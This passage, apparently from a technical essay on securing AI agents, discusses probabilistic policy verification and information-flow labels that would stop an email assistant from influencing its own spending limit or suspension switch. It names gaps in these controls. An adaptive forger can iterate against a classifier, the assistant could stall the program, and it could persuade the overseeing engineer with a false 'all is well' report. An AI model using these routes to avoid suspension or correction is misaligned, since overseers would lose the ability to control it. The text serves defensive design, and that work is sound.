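Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, instead calculate an upper bound on the chance that the action as a whole breaks the policy. With two messages whose probabilities are p₁ and p₂,

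$$\max(p_1,p_2)\le P(\text{at least one is confidential})\le \min(p_1+p_2,\,1).$$

The chance is between 45% and 70%, depending on how the two are related, and would be about 59% if they were independent. The method uses the worst case, 70%, so a monitor with a 50% limit would block the summary. An exact calculation takes too long when an agent has taken many steps, so the method uses a faster approximation that may overstate the risk but never understates it.

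The method assumes that attackers can't change how often the classifiers fail. The researchers don't test this assumption, and it is doubtful for the email assistant. If a detector catches all of 300 forged invoices in a test, and future forgeries resemble those, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of them. But a forger with a copy of the detector could keep revising an invoice until it passed, and the 1% estimate would no longer apply. Even without such a forger, the chance that at least one of 50 forgeries gets through could be close to 50%.

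### When the AI is the untrusted source

To protect something from the AI, an engineer can reverse the labeling, so that the AI's own output is the untrusted source and the protected record or decision is the destination. Suppose the email assistant may propose payments but must not influence its own spending limit or the switch that suspends it. With labels that list possible writers, everything the assistant produces would carry its name, and the software would accept a new spending limit only if that name was not on the label. This would block a limit that the assistant wrote, one that another program calculated from the assistant's report, and one that came from a note the assistant had saved months earlier.

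The systems above trust the planner, so they would need changes. In LLMbda, each model response inherits its conversation's label, so an engineer could put an "AI" label on the conversation before the model first responds. By the noninterference theorem, nothing in that conversation could then change a value that lacks the label, except by stopping the program. The engineer would also have to prevent the model from writing endorsements, for instance by rejecting any generated code that contains one, an option Garby and colleagues describe.

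Explicit secrecy would be too weak here because it doesn't cover implicit flows, such as an error report that makes the program skip the step that suspends the assistant. LLMbda's theorem rules out these flows, but the assistant could still stall the program, so the suspension switch should run on a separate timer that doesn't wait for the assistant.

Within the software, this guarantee is much stronger than anything an auditor could establish by sampling. It limits the AI's ability to influence the record, not just its actual effect. It covers even secret codes, because the check depends on where a message came from rather than what it contains. It doesn't cover routes that the labels don't track, such as the timing of the AI's actions or another company's software that reads its emails.

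The most important untracked route for influence is through a person. An engineer might read the assistant's report that all is well and decide not to suspend the assistant. The software records the decision as hers alone, even if the assistant persuaded her. FIDES, as Costa and colleagues describe it, treats replies to the user as inconsequential by default. SPA checks what appears on the user's screen and hides items that break the policy, but it can't track what the user does with the text she is allowed to read.

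The engineer could extend the label to the person's decisions by marking every decision she makes after reading the report as partly the assistant's. The software would then have to refuse her decision about the switch. Applied consistently, this rule would bar everyone who had read the assistant's output from overseeing it, including the people who know its behavior best. For the news assistant, it would mean rejecting every reader's vote. In practice, the operator has to endorse people's decisions, along with any persuasion that came before them.

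An operator can still limit what the AI shows to the person who controls the switch. A daily report that can only be "normal", "warning" or "fault" carries at most 1.6 bits, which leaves little room for persuasion, though a false "normal" could mislead the person. A news assistant can't be limited this way because people use it for the text it writes, so measuring its effect on their votes still requires an experiment.
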